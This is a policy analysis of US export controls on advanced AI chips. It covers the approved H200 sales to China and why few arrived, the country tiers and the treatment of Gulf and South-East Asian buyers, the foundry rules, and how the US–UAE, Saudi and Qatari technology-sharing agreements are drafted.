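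### What the licence records show

Export licence applications are normally confidential. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish records of Nvidia's and AMD's applications for China. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), the companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips. By 11 May BIS had approved 21 applications covering 879,868 chips, about 26 per cent of the total requested and an average of about 42,000 chips per licence.

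The cap alone would probably have ruled out the full request. To send 3.4 million chips to China, Nvidia and AMD would have needed to ship at least 6.8 million H200s and MI325Xs to American users, which is more than Epoch AI's estimate of Nvidia's total AI chip output for 2026.

The four buyers that drew the most attention were Tencent, with 150,000 chips, Alibaba with 75,000, Baidu with 43,000 and the carmaker BYD with 4,000. Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that Alibaba received 8 per cent of the about 950,000 chips it had requested, while the other three received their full requests. BIS also refused or returned requests for sites in South-East Asia, which fits the rule, since it kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' facilities outside China.

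All four companies are now on a Pentagon list of businesses accused of aiding China's military. Chris McGuire, a former American official, called it "astonishing" that such companies had received more than 30 per cent of the approved chips, according to Outlook India. The four received 272,000 chips, or 31 per cent. But when BIS approved the sales, the Pentagon had formally listed only Tencent, which received 17 per cent. The Pentagon added the other three in February 2026, withdrew that version of the list, and added them again in June.

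That still leaves 150,000 chips for Tencent, which the Pentagon had listed in January 2025. The rule bars military end users and organisations on the Commerce Department's Entity List, but it does not mention the Pentagon's list. The two departments therefore reached different conclusions about Tencent, and BIS has not publicly explained why the company passed its screening.

Some of the companies handling the chips raise further doubts. The committee said that Nvidia had asked to use possible smuggling fronts to help with its sales. Attack of the Fanboy's *Chinese university with military ties buys Nvidia chips despite trade ban* summarises a New York Times investigation of New Matrix, a company that the US government had approved to assemble H200s into computers. The newspaper found no clear sign of the company at its listed address, and Chinese corporate records connected its owners to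 an investment fund that the United States had blacklisted in 2024. An official who visited the address before approving the company would have had reason to ask more questions, though these findings do not prove that New Matrix diverted any chips.

### Why so few chips arrived

The figures below come from different dates and count different things, so one cannot simply be subtracted from another, but they show how far deliveries fell short of the licences.

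| Stage | Chips | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Requested by Nvidia and AMD, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million | House Foreign Affairs Committee |
| Approved by BIS by May 2026 | 879,868 | House Foreign Affairs Committee |
| Stored in Hong Kong, November 2026 | About 600,000 | CNA |
| Purchases that Beijing was reportedly ready to allow, July 2026 | Fewer than 200,000 | CNA |
| Received by each of several large Chinese internet companies | About 10,000 | CNA |

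American licensing caused the first delay. Trump announced the sales in December 2025, and by May 2026 BIS had cleared about ten Chinese buyers, but none had received a chip. Nvidia said review and licensing took more than half a year. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July there had been "minimal exports" of H200s so far, Shepardson and Freifeld reported.

Negotiating the licence conditions took up part of that time. In early 2026 the Commerce Department showed Nvidia a draft, and Nvidia passed it to Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu. The Chinese companies suggested changes, which Nvidia's lawyer, Tim Teter, presented to American agencies on a call. This account comes from a congressional summary of Teter's testimony, reported in Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US on planned* (2026). It is unclear whether the department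 accepted any changes. The department replied that its agencies have long discussed proposed conditions with applicants.

Consulting the buyers is useful because a condition they cannot carry out will not protect anyone. But these buyers also had an interest in weak conditions. Without the drafts from before and after the call, outsiders cannot tell whether the companies wanted to make the conditions workable or to weaken them.

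By the summer, the Chinese government was the bigger obstacle. Covington had warned of this in January, citing reports that Chinese officials would refuse most H200 imports, with exceptions such as university research. In July, officials softened this position, telling companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited quantities for training models but should prefer Chinese chips for running them. Analysts quoted in The Star's *Why China is finally letting AI firms buy the Nvidia H200* (2026) saw this as a temporary way to ease a shortage of training capacity while China still aimed for self-sufficiency.

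The first deliveries followed in August, with China approving them one by one. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company had to keep most of its American allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland. This clashed with the American presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites abroad. Hong Kong was one place that could satisfy both governments, because it lies outside the mainland but American export rules treat it as part of China. That may help explain why about 600,000 H200s were in storage there by November.

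Nvidia's accounts give a better idea of actual sales. The company reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, about 2.2 per cent of its data-centre revenue, up from below 1 per cent in the previous quarter. At an assumed price of $20,000 to $40,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy 60,000 to 120,000 H200s, which is consistent with Beijing's reported ceiling of 200,000.

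The Hong Kong stockpile is harder to reconcile with these accounts. At $20,000 each, 600,000 chips would cost $12 billion, several times what Nvidia recorded in the two quarters combined. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of these as sales, or CNA's two anonymous sources overstated the number of chips.

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had stopped shipping licensed H200-generation products to China and had left them out of its forecast. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) noted that Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Beijing's restrictions are an obvious possible cause, since the warehouse was already full and Nvidia had little reason to send more chips. Washington had also become less supportive of the sales. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for them, had left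 as chief executive the week before over reports of a relationship with an alleged Chinese spy, an allegation that China denies. On 16 November the administration had moved to tighten controls on chip exports to several other countries.

### The arguments over the rule

Officials who supported the sales hoped to slow Huawei. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, argued that Chinese chipmakers would try less hard to catch up if their customers could buy American chips. BusinessWorld's *Trump's greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers* reports that Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, called this argument a "fantasy". In written testimony published as FDD's *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026), Pottinger warned that myths about the competition with China were putting American policymakers on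 a losing path.

Events in 2026 favoured Pottinger's argument over Sacks's, which depended on Chinese companies buying American chips instead of Huawei's. Beijing let few of them do so. It allowed in some H200s for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and told companies to favour domestic chips for running models. Huawei therefore kept most of the market that the sales were supposed to take from it, and the displacement rate in the earlier calculation stayed close to zero.

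Supporters could rightly say that Beijing's restrictions prevented a fair test of the policy, but the restrictions were foreseeable. A government that relaxes a control to make a rival dependent should expect the rival to recognize that aim. Chinese authorities had already warned about the H20 in 2025, and reports of a near-ban on H200 imports appeared in the same week as the rule.

The White House had another reason to think the chips were safe to sell. The House Select Committee on China (2025) wrote to the Commerce Secretary about press reports that officials had compared Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system with Nvidia's Blackwell-based NVL72 and found they performed equally well. If Huawei could already match Blackwell, selling China the older H200 would add little to what it already had. The officials also reportedly expected Huawei to be able to make "a few million" of its Ascend 910C chips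 in 2026.

Both parts of this reasoning are weak. The number in each product's name is the number of chips it contains, so Huawei needed more than five times as many chips to match Nvidia's system. The committee likewise said that Huawei was compensating for weaker chips by linking more of them together. This works only if Huawei can make enough chips, and the forecast of a few million looks too high beside Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million for all of Huawei's AI chips in 2026. Prices are also a sign of a shortage. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier.

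Kessler defended the rule more modestly, arguing that controls should change with technology and that sales under controlled conditions would strengthen the American technology industry. But even in its best quarter, the trade brought in only about 2.2% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, and the company gave it up without apparent damage to its business.

Critics worry most about military use. Nvidia answers that the Chinese military would be foolish to depend on American technology. Yet Reuters' *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* found that Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does research on military aircraft and missiles, had bought two H200s in October 2026 for 874,700 yuan, about $123,000. The university has been on the US Entity List since 2001. It bought the chips for its management school from a Chinese reseller. It also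 signed five contracts that year to rent computing power from Chinese companies.

The procurement record does not show that the two chips came in under an American licence. They could have been smuggled, and two H200s in a management school do not amount to a weapons programme. The rental contracts are a bigger problem for the rule, because BIS relies on Chinese cloud companies to refuse such customers. Reuters reviewed 26 Chinese procurement and corporate records from 2026 and found other universities and research institutes buying or renting restricted Nvidia chips through domestic suppliers. If those suppliers already serve blacklisted customers, a written description of their customer checks is a poor safeguard.

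Defenders of the licensing process can argue that it was restrained. BIS turned down or left undecided about three-quarters of the chips requested, and Nvidia said the licences carried "strict conditions and limited volumes", according to Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. Chinese companies also received far fewer chips than BIS approved. If they received 100,000 H200s, near the upper end of what Nvidia's sales suggest, the relaxation added about 9 per cent to the roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents China was expected to make in 2026.

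However, the approved total would have added about 80 per cent. Chinese officials kept most of it out, so BIS cannot take credit for that limit, and Beijing could lift it. The chips reportedly stored in Hong Kong equal more than half of China's expected output for 2026. Although Nvidia has decided to stop shipping, the owners of those chips could still send them across the border if Beijing approves.

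## Choosing which countries get easier access

Most countries that want American AI chips are neither close allies of the United States nor its rivals. Selling to them earns money and ties them to American technology, but Chinese companies may end up buying or renting the same chips. Since January 2025 the United States has tried ranking every country at once, giving better terms to a few partners, and restricting sales to countries from which it believes chips reach China.

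### The AI Diffusion Rule's three tiers

BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule a week before President Biden left office. The agency wanted to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while rewarding countries and companies that accepted security conditions, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

Companies from the 18 allies in the top tier could largely avoid the new licensing. Globes' *Biden includes Israel in graphics processor export restrictions* lists these allies as Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and 11 other European countries. The bottom tier, which included China, Russia and Iran, faced an almost complete ban. Holland & Knight's *New Export Controls Could Affect Israeli AI Industry* (2025) explains that about 150 countries fell in between.

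A country in the middle tier could import chips up to a national allowance, which Globes put at 50,000 advanced processors for 2025 to 2027. Buyers had two easier routes. A customer could buy up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The White House described this as about 1,700 advanced chips, which matches the H100 at 15,832 TPP per chip (26.9 million ÷ 15,832 ≈ 1,700). Data-centre operators that met security standards could also apply for trusted status, called validated end-user authorisation. Those standards would start to apply in January 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025).

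BIS set the small-order limit in TPP, so customers would have been able to buy fewer chips as the chips got faster. The limit of 26.9 million TPP covers only 498 of Nvidia's B300s.

The main advantage of worldwide tiers was that smugglers could not simply move to another country, because every country outside the top tier had a limit. The disadvantage was that the United States had to rank friendly countries in public. Poland, Romania and Hungary belong to NATO but were in the middle tier, as were Ukraine and Israel. Globes called Israel's placement a severe blow to the country, where some companies whose chips the rule restricted develop processors.

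In May 2025, amid protests from industry and from American partners and allies, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, Morrison Foerster reports. Chip companies had reason to object because the rule capped their sales in most of the world.

For the next 18 months BIS enforced roughly the list of restricted countries it had drawn up in October 2023. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) gives that list, which includes the Gulf states, Pakistan and much of Central Asia, but not Israel, Poland, Singapore or Malaysia. Buyers in those four countries therefore needed no licence unless they had a Chinese parent company or served a barred user. When BIS rescinded the tiers in November 2026, it kept a list of restricted countries and added to it.

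### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE gained access in steps. It had needed licences since 2023, and although BIS officially presumed approval, the Biden administration slowed approvals. In May 2025 the Trump administration agreed a framework under which it planned to approve up to 500,000 chips a year for the UAE, a fifth of them for G42. *US approves some Nvidia chip sales to UAE* (Hawkins, 2025) reported that the first licences, issued that autumn, covered several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips but none for G42.

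In November 2025 BIS approved the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for G42, according to NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain*. At a TPP of 54,000 each, these chips have about as much processing power as 119,000 H100s. If the Diffusion Rule's allowance was also measured in H100s, BIS approved more than twice as much processing power for G42 as the rule would have let the UAE import in three years.

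In July 2026 BIS dropped the licence requirement for some Emirati buyers. Much of the rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, does not concern chips. BIS took the UAE out of country groups D:3, which covers concerns about chemical and biological weapons, and D:4, which covers missiles. Previously, an American company could not use the usual exception for temporary exports to show a drone subject to missile controls at an Emirati trade fair. Moving the UAE to group A:5 also made exports there eligible for a licence exception called Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), which covers some military goods, satellites and equipment for uses such as oil production and nuclear power.

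The chip exemption covers only certain recipients, and not all of them can use STA.

| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced chips without a licence | STA | Stated expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
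| Other companies, including state-owned ones | No | No | Not applicable |

G42 and Core42 have until April 2027 to become American companies. If they do not, they must apply to BIS to stay on the list. BIS also said it would look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company.

Any other company can ask to join the list. The Commerce Secretary decides within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Departments of Defense and Energy, which help judge ordinary licence applications, have no stated role in this decision.

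BIS justified the upgrade mainly by the UAE's value as a partner. The United States had named it a Major Defense Partner in 2024, and the two countries work together against Iran and the armed groups Iran supports. BIS cited Emirati help during Operation Epic Fury, the American military campaign against Iran. It also described the UAE as America's largest trading partner in the Middle East and valued Emirati investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion.

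These are good reasons to reward the UAE, but they do little to show whether chips would be safe there. BIS addressed safety by pointing to the country's export control system and the American export control officer stationed there, but it gave no figures for inspections, seizures or refused shipments. It also did not discuss Emirati ties with China, which had worried American officials for years and which some in the Trump administration still raised in 2025.

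BIS did not say outright why it exempted particular companies instead of the whole UAE, but its description of the country suggests the reason. It called the UAE a global logistics hub and acknowledged that smuggling networks might try to exploit its new status. If BIS had exempted every Emirati buyer, any trading company in Dubai could have imported chips without an American official knowing who wanted them. With a list, BIS knows who is supposed to hold the chips, and it can remove one company without downgrading the UAE, a military partner. Listed companies must still obey the separate rules against supplying barred users.

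The November 2026 rule kept this arrangement. Holland & Knight describes a licence requirement for the UAE with an exception for transactions involving only preapproved organisations. BIS had to name the UAE separately because the country had left D:4 and the worldwide requirement was ending. Otherwise, the destination-based requirement would not have applied to any Emirati buyer.

### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

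Saudi Arabia started from much the same position as the UAE. In November 2025 BIS approved equal quantities of chips for G42 and Humain, an AI company owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund. That week Saudi Arabia raised its pledge to invest in the United States from $600 billion to $1 trillion, according to Qazinform's *U.S. approves AI chip exports to Saudi and UAE tech firms*.

The US then treated the two countries differently. Saudi Arabia has no list of companies that can import chips without a licence, so Humain still depends on individual approvals. Semafor's *Video AI startup shifts compute to Saudi as AI chips arrive* reported that Humain expected to need 400,000 chips over four years. The 35,000 it could buy in 2025 were less than 9 per cent of that total.

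Humain nevertheless kept expanding. *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (The National, October 2026) reported that the company planned to install about 27,000 more Nvidia chips. About 6,000 were to arrive from the end of 2026 and the rest from mid-2027, subject to final agreements. An unnamed American customer was due to use 50 of the plan's 84 megawatts.

BIS has not explained why it upgraded only the UAE. One possible reason is the UAE's part in the campaign against Iran, and another is its export control system. Commercial promises probably do not explain the difference, since both countries pledged enormous sums.

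A year later, on 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department announced a much larger approval for Qatar, covering 300,000 advanced chips. Up to 200,000 are for American-owned data centres in Qatar, and the rest are for QAI, a state-owned company, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026). The total in the headline also includes the more than 200,000 chips that Nvidia's partners plan to use in Israel by 2030, so it combines a government approval with a business plan and does not show how many chips have been delivered.

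### Five countries with a diversion risk

One week before the Qatar announcement, BIS released a rule requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes BIS as saying that these countries presented "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion".

Concern about South-East Asia had been building for years. National Law Review reports that after the United States restricted sales to China, the four Asian countries on the list became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips, far out of proportion to their economies. Much of this trade was probably lawful, because Chinese companies could rent the chips from data centres there, but investigators suspected smuggling too. CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* links the rule to Megaspeed,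 a Singapore cloud company that has been accused of funnelling Nvidia chips to China but says its business is lawful.

None of this explains why Brazil is on the list. Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies, told CNA that most of the cases reported in the previous two years had passed through South-East Asia.

BIS reviews applications for the five countries case by case. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) notes that officials consider how effective each country's export controls are and how well it works with BIS on enforcement. The governments can improve both. Malaysia's trade minister had said the week before that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. BIS also threatened to impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion and to lower their status in the American system.

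Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access and Imposes Steeper Requirements on Foundries* (2026) explains that BIS still presumes approval for most applications from countries that were already on the list because they belong to groups D:1 or D:4. The odd result is that an application from Singapore gets a more sceptical review, at least on paper, than one from Saudi Arabia or Pakistan.

A supplier needs no licence to ship to any of the five countries if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. An American cloud provider can therefore bring chips into Malaysia without the licence that a Malaysian telecoms company would need. The supplier must still report these shipments to BIS, and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the reports are due by the first business day of the following month.

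Hendrichs expects new projects with Chinese links to be delayed by months, and says lenders will hold back until they know when the chips will arrive. Customers who rent from an American provider are less affected, so the requirement gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones, whether or not officials intended it.

A list of risky countries disrupts far less trade than worldwide tiers do, but BIS can draw it up only after seeing where chips have leaked. A smuggler who used to ship through Malaysia can try a neighbour not on the list, such as the Philippines. BIS can add countries, but it would again be acting after smugglers had started using the route.

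### The test for chip designers

The same rule also affected companies in Israel, but in a different way. Most chip designers have no factory, so they send their designs to a foundry such as TSMC. A Chinese company could obtain a powerful AI chip by ordering its own design from a foreign foundry, perhaps through a front company. To prevent this, BIS makes foundries and packaging companies presume that certain chips are advanced AI chips unless the designer passes a test.

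The presumption applies to far more than data-centre chips. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) explains that it covers logic chips made with 16- or 14-nanometre technology or better that also meet criteria for the number of transistors. Manufacturers have used this technology for about ten years, including in chips for phones and cars.

A designer can pass the test in two main ways:

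- BIS approves it individually after an application.
- It counts as "authorised", which depends partly on where it has its headquarters. PolicyRisk's *Government Makes Computer Chip Exports Even More Bureaucratic Nightmare* gives the eligible places as Taiwan and the countries in groups A:1 and A:5.

Group A:1 consists of most members of the Wassenaar Arrangement. Israel is in neither group, so its designers cannot count as authorised. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for any that BIS has not already approved, because foundries now need a licence to deliver chips covered by the rule. In April, BIS (2026) had extended a deadline in the scheme from 13 April to 31 December 2026, which gave designers more time to seek approval but did not help those not yet approved.

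The outcome looks like an accident of how countries are grouped. Israel can import Nvidia's best chips without a licence, yet a small Israeli company may be unable to receive a phone chip it designed itself. The UAE joined Country Group A:5 in July, so an Emirati designer appears to meet the headquarters condition that an Israeli one fails.

The disruption may extend beyond Israel. TSMC reportedly held back shipments to Chinese and other chip designers while it checked their compliance, although it has not confirmed this.

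### Korean factories in China

Samsung and SK hynix, the South Korean memory-chip makers, have large factories in China that depend on American equipment. In 2023 the Biden administration let them import most of this equipment without individual licences, under the same validated end-user programme that the Diffusion Rule later extended for data centres. They had an advantage over Chinese chipmakers because South Korea was an ally.

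The Trump administration cut this relaxation back. In August 2025 BIS announced that it would end the standing permission, complaining that no American-owned factory in China had the same privilege (BIS, *News and Updates*, 2026). BIS promised licences for running the existing factories but not for expanding them or upgrading their technology. PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2025) gives 31 December 2025 as the end date and reports that BIS expected about 1,000 more licence applications a year.

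The two Korean companies then moved to one-year licences. They are still treated better than advanced Chinese factories, but worse than before. Washington can reconsider every year, which makes it harder for the companies to plan investments that take several years to pay off.

### Which factors fit the outcomes

The table lists these decisions alongside the factors that might explain them. A major non-NATO ally is a country with easier access to defence trade under American law, but the status does not include a promise to defend it.

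| Partner | Alliance | Investment linked to chip access | Diversion record | Chinese ties | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Treaty ally | No known link | No prominent case | Samsung and SK hynix factories in China | No chip licence at home; annual equipment licences for factories in China |
| Israel | Major non-NATO ally | No known link | No prominent case | Not a stated concern | No chip licence; designers need individual approval |
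| UAE | Major Defense Partner | Matching investment in the United States | Feared, as a trading hub | G42 promised to drop Huawei | No licence for government and named companies |
| Saudi Arabia | Major non-NATO ally | $1 trillion pledged in the week of approval | Feared | Humain promised not to buy from Huawei | Licence needed; approval presumed |
| Qatar | Major non-NATO ally | No known link | Feared | Part of a general concern about the Gulf | Licence needed; 300,000 chips approved |
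| Singapore | Close defence partner | No known link | Megaspeed investigation | Many Chinese cloud customers | Licence needed, except for American companies |
| Malaysia and Indonesia | None | No known link | High risk, according to BIS | Many Chinese cloud customers | Same as Singapore |
| Thailand | Major non-NATO ally | No known link | High risk, according to BIS | Chinese demand for data centres | Same as Singapore |
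| Brazil | Major non-NATO ally | No known link | High risk, according to BIS | Not a prominent concern | Same as Singapore |

Alliance with the United States only partly explains which countries get easier access. BIS put Thailand and Brazil under the new licence requirement, although they have the same formal ally status as Israel and Qatar. South Korea was in the Diffusion Rule's top tier, but its companies still lost their standing permission in China.

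Investment fits the Gulf cases better. The first Emirati licences came only after the UAE had made concrete plans to invest a matching amount in the United States. But Saudi Arabia also pledged to invest and did not get the same status as the UAE, and the Gulf states also had military value and good relations with President Trump. With so few cases, nobody can separate the effect of investment from the effects of these other factors.

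The record of chip diversion explains why BIS restricted South-East Asia but not Israel. On 23 November BIS also put seven companies from Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand on the Entity List, according to PolicyRisk. The record does not clearly explain why BIS upgraded the UAE and restricted Singapore within about four months, since both are trading hubs with Chinese business ties. The Gulf has fewer public cases of diversion, but that is weak evidence of safety because the United States had let few advanced chips into the region before late 2025. The UAE may be easier to supervise because a handful of large companies hold most of its chips, whereas South-East Asia has many smaller operators.

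American ownership best fits the pattern of who gets easier access. Eight of the ten companies on the UAE list are American, and the other two have been told to become American. American owners will run the data centres that hold up to two-thirds of Qatar's chips, and American companies need no licence in the five countries that BIS considers risky. Saudi Arabia is a partial exception because it is not one of those five, so American companies are not exempt there.

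American ownership makes enforcement easier because BIS can demand records from a company at home and punish it there. It also keeps more of the profit in the United States, so we can't tell from the pattern which motive mattered more. American ownership does not guarantee that chips stay where they should. One of the diversion investigations mentioned in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* involves servers from Supermicro, an American company. BIS seems to recognise that ownership is a limited safeguard, because its new control on renting computing power to Chinese companies has no exception for American operators, as WilmerHale points out.

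## Writing a technology-sharing agreement

In a technology-sharing agreement, a government grants access to controlled technology in return for commitments from the partner. The United States made such agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia in 2025 and with Qatar in 2026. The governments have published only some of the terms, and those are often vague.

### What each side gives

The exporter mainly offers chips. It can add cloud services, access to its best models, faster licence decisions, and loans or guarantees from public lenders. The partner can offer investment, land and electricity. It can also introduce security rules, limit its use of Chinese equipment, and adopt similar export controls to support the exporter's.

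The UAE offered most of these in May 2025. G42 was to build a ten-square-mile campus of data centres in Abu Dhabi, with 5 gigawatts of capacity powered by nuclear, solar and gas plants, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Lennart Heim of the RAND Corporation said that capacity could support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, The National (2025) reported. The UAE also agreed to bring its national security rules closer to American ones and to fund data centres in the United States, according to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*.

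### Which promises are binding

The official four-paragraph summary of the deal, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, gives no number of chips, end date or procedure for disputes. The United States agreed to "facilitate deeper technology cooperation", starting with a 1-gigawatt data centre, and both governments agreed to set up a working group within 30 days. The group held its first interagency meeting on 26 March 2026, ten months after the deal, according to a State Department release that UAE Preferred reprinted.

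Saudi Arabia and the United States signed a Strategic AI Partnership in November 2025. Their *Joint Statement* (2025) called the signing a "historic step". The think tank AGSI said the partnership covers the supply of advanced chips, but its lofty wording could look like "agreements to make agreements". AGSI found more substance in the chip licences that BIS approved around the same time.

Those licences are the legally enforceable part. They depend on G42 and Humain meeting security and reporting requirements, which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* does not specify. G42 also has a 2024 contract with Microsoft. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes the contract's standards on cybersecurity, export controls and data protection as binding. The two governments helped shape the contract, but the parties to it are companies.

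BIS can punish a company that breaks the conditions of a licence, but nothing the governments have published would let the UAE or Saudi Arabia compel the United States to keep approving chips.

| Arrangement | Form | Promised or planned | Approved or delivered by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–UAE, May 2025 | Political framework, with binding terms in licences | 5 GW campus; a reported 500,000 chips a year; $1.4 trillion of Emirati investment | 35,000 chips approved for G42; first batch delivered by May 2026, size undisclosed |
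| US–Saudi Arabia, November 2025 | Political partnership, with binding terms in licences | $1 trillion of Saudi investment; Humain plans up to 600,000 Nvidia units in three years | 35,000 chips approved for Humain |
| US–Qatar, November 2026 | Partnership, full text unpublished | Up to 300,000 chips through 2028 | Approval agreed in principle; no reported deliveries |
| Pax Silica declaration, November 2026 | Political declaration by ten countries | No quantities | Five working groups proposed |

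### Quantity and schedule

Reuters' sources, not the official summary, gave the figure of 500,000 chips a year for the UAE. At that rate, filling the campus would take five years. G42's reported share was 100,000 a year, so the 35,000 chips approved in November 2025 were about a third of one year's supply. Neither government had published a commitment to supply that share, so G42 could not claim that one had been broken.

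A partner that doesn't know when chips will arrive may build power stations and halls too early. In May 2025, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* gave a plan for 200 megawatts in 2026, which the UAE Embassy has since raised to 500 megawatts. At Heim's ratio of about 2 kilowatts per chip, 500 megawatts would power 250,000 B200s. That is seven times the number approved for G42, though American companies will supply some of the chips. The gap is wider in Saudi Arabia. SpaceDaily reported that Humain plans for 600,000 units, which is 17 times the number approved for it in 2025.

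Vague terms can also hurt the exporter. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) promises licences for up to 300,000 "advanced chips" without naming a model. Their total TPP would be 4.7 billion if they were all H200s, 16.2 billion if they were all GB300s, and higher with later chips. An annual TPP limit, with a rule on whether unused amounts carry over, would make the agreed amount clear to both sides.

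Headline totals are also hard to compare. The Wall Street Journal compared Qatar's 300,000 chips with the 35,000 that Saudi Arabia and the UAE could each buy. But each of the two earlier approvals went to a single local company, so the closest equivalent is QAI's 100,000, spread over about two years.

Limiting the number of chips has become a less useful way to influence the UAE. In July 2026, BIS began letting listed organisations import chips without a licence, so individual licences no longer cap how many they may buy.

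### Who owns and runs the data centre

Owning chips and operating them give different kinds of control. The operator decides who can log in, keeps the records and can cut off a customer, while the owner keeps the chips if the operator leaves.

The Commerce Department's announcement of the Abu Dhabi campus gives two accounts of who will operate it. According to the main text, G42 will build the campus and operate it "in partnership with several US companies". In a quotation further down, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promises that American companies will operate the data centres. G42's staff could have administrator access to every machine under the first account, but might have none under the second.

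The Qatar deal is similarly ambiguous. The Commerce Department describes the sites for the 200,000 chips as operated by American companies, while The Wall Street Journal describes them as American-owned. If a Qatari company owns the building and the chips, an American operator could lose control of both in a dispute with that company. An agreement can guard against this by stating who owns the chips, who appoints the administrators, and what happens to the hardware if the operator withdraws.

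### Who may use it

The announcement of the Abu Dhabi campus reserves the site's computing power for American "hyperscalers", the companies that run the largest cloud services, and for "approved cloud service providers". It doesn't specify who approves a provider or by what standard.

The larger problem is that cloud providers rent computing power to other companies. The campus is meant to serve everyone within 3,200 kilometres, almost half of the world's population, so it could have customers in dozens of countries. A Chinese company could rent through a subsidiary or a local reseller unless the provider checks who ultimately owns its customers. The UAE and the United States promised to improve these "know your customer" checks together, but the published texts don't specify how far up the chain of ownership a provider must look or whether it must check what the customer is computing. BIS's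 November 2026 rule on remote access now settles part of this by requiring data centres to look for direct and indirect Chinese ownership.

### Inspection

The UAE has accepted more monitoring than most buyers. Organisations there that receive controlled American technology must follow a set of protocols called the Regulated Technology Environment. According to Al Otaiba, these include regular audits, third-party validation and oversight by both governments.

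G42 is also testing what it calls a common operating picture, a system that would show American partners in real time how the chips are being used. According to the UAE Embassy, it tracks every workload cryptographically. That could reveal chips that have gone missing or accounts that should not exist. It would be less effective at exposing a front company, because even an accurate record of a customer's activity does not show who controls the customer.

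Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge of the partnership, called this system "a voluntary framework", so G42 could presumably stop using it without breaching the agreement. The word "regular" is also too loose for audits, because it could mean a yearly visit by an auditor G42 chooses or a surprise inspection every month. The overdue checks on American computers in China showed the danger of letting the host government decide the timing. The agreement should set the frequency, the notice period and the choice of auditor, and require shipments to stop automatically if an inspector is refused entry.

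### Matching investment

The UAE promised to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. This is more precise than promising a sum of money, because officials can measure a data centre's power. But investing in, building and financing a data centre can involve very different levels of commitment.

Suppose an American data centre of 1 gigawatt costs $40 billion and an Emirati fund pays $4 billion of it. (Both figures are invented.) If any share of the financing counts as a match, the fund could match the full 5-gigawatt campus with five such investments, totalling $20 billion. If the fund gets credit only for the share it paid for, it would need fifty investments, totalling $200 billion. The promise also doesn't exclude data centres that other investors would have financed anyway.

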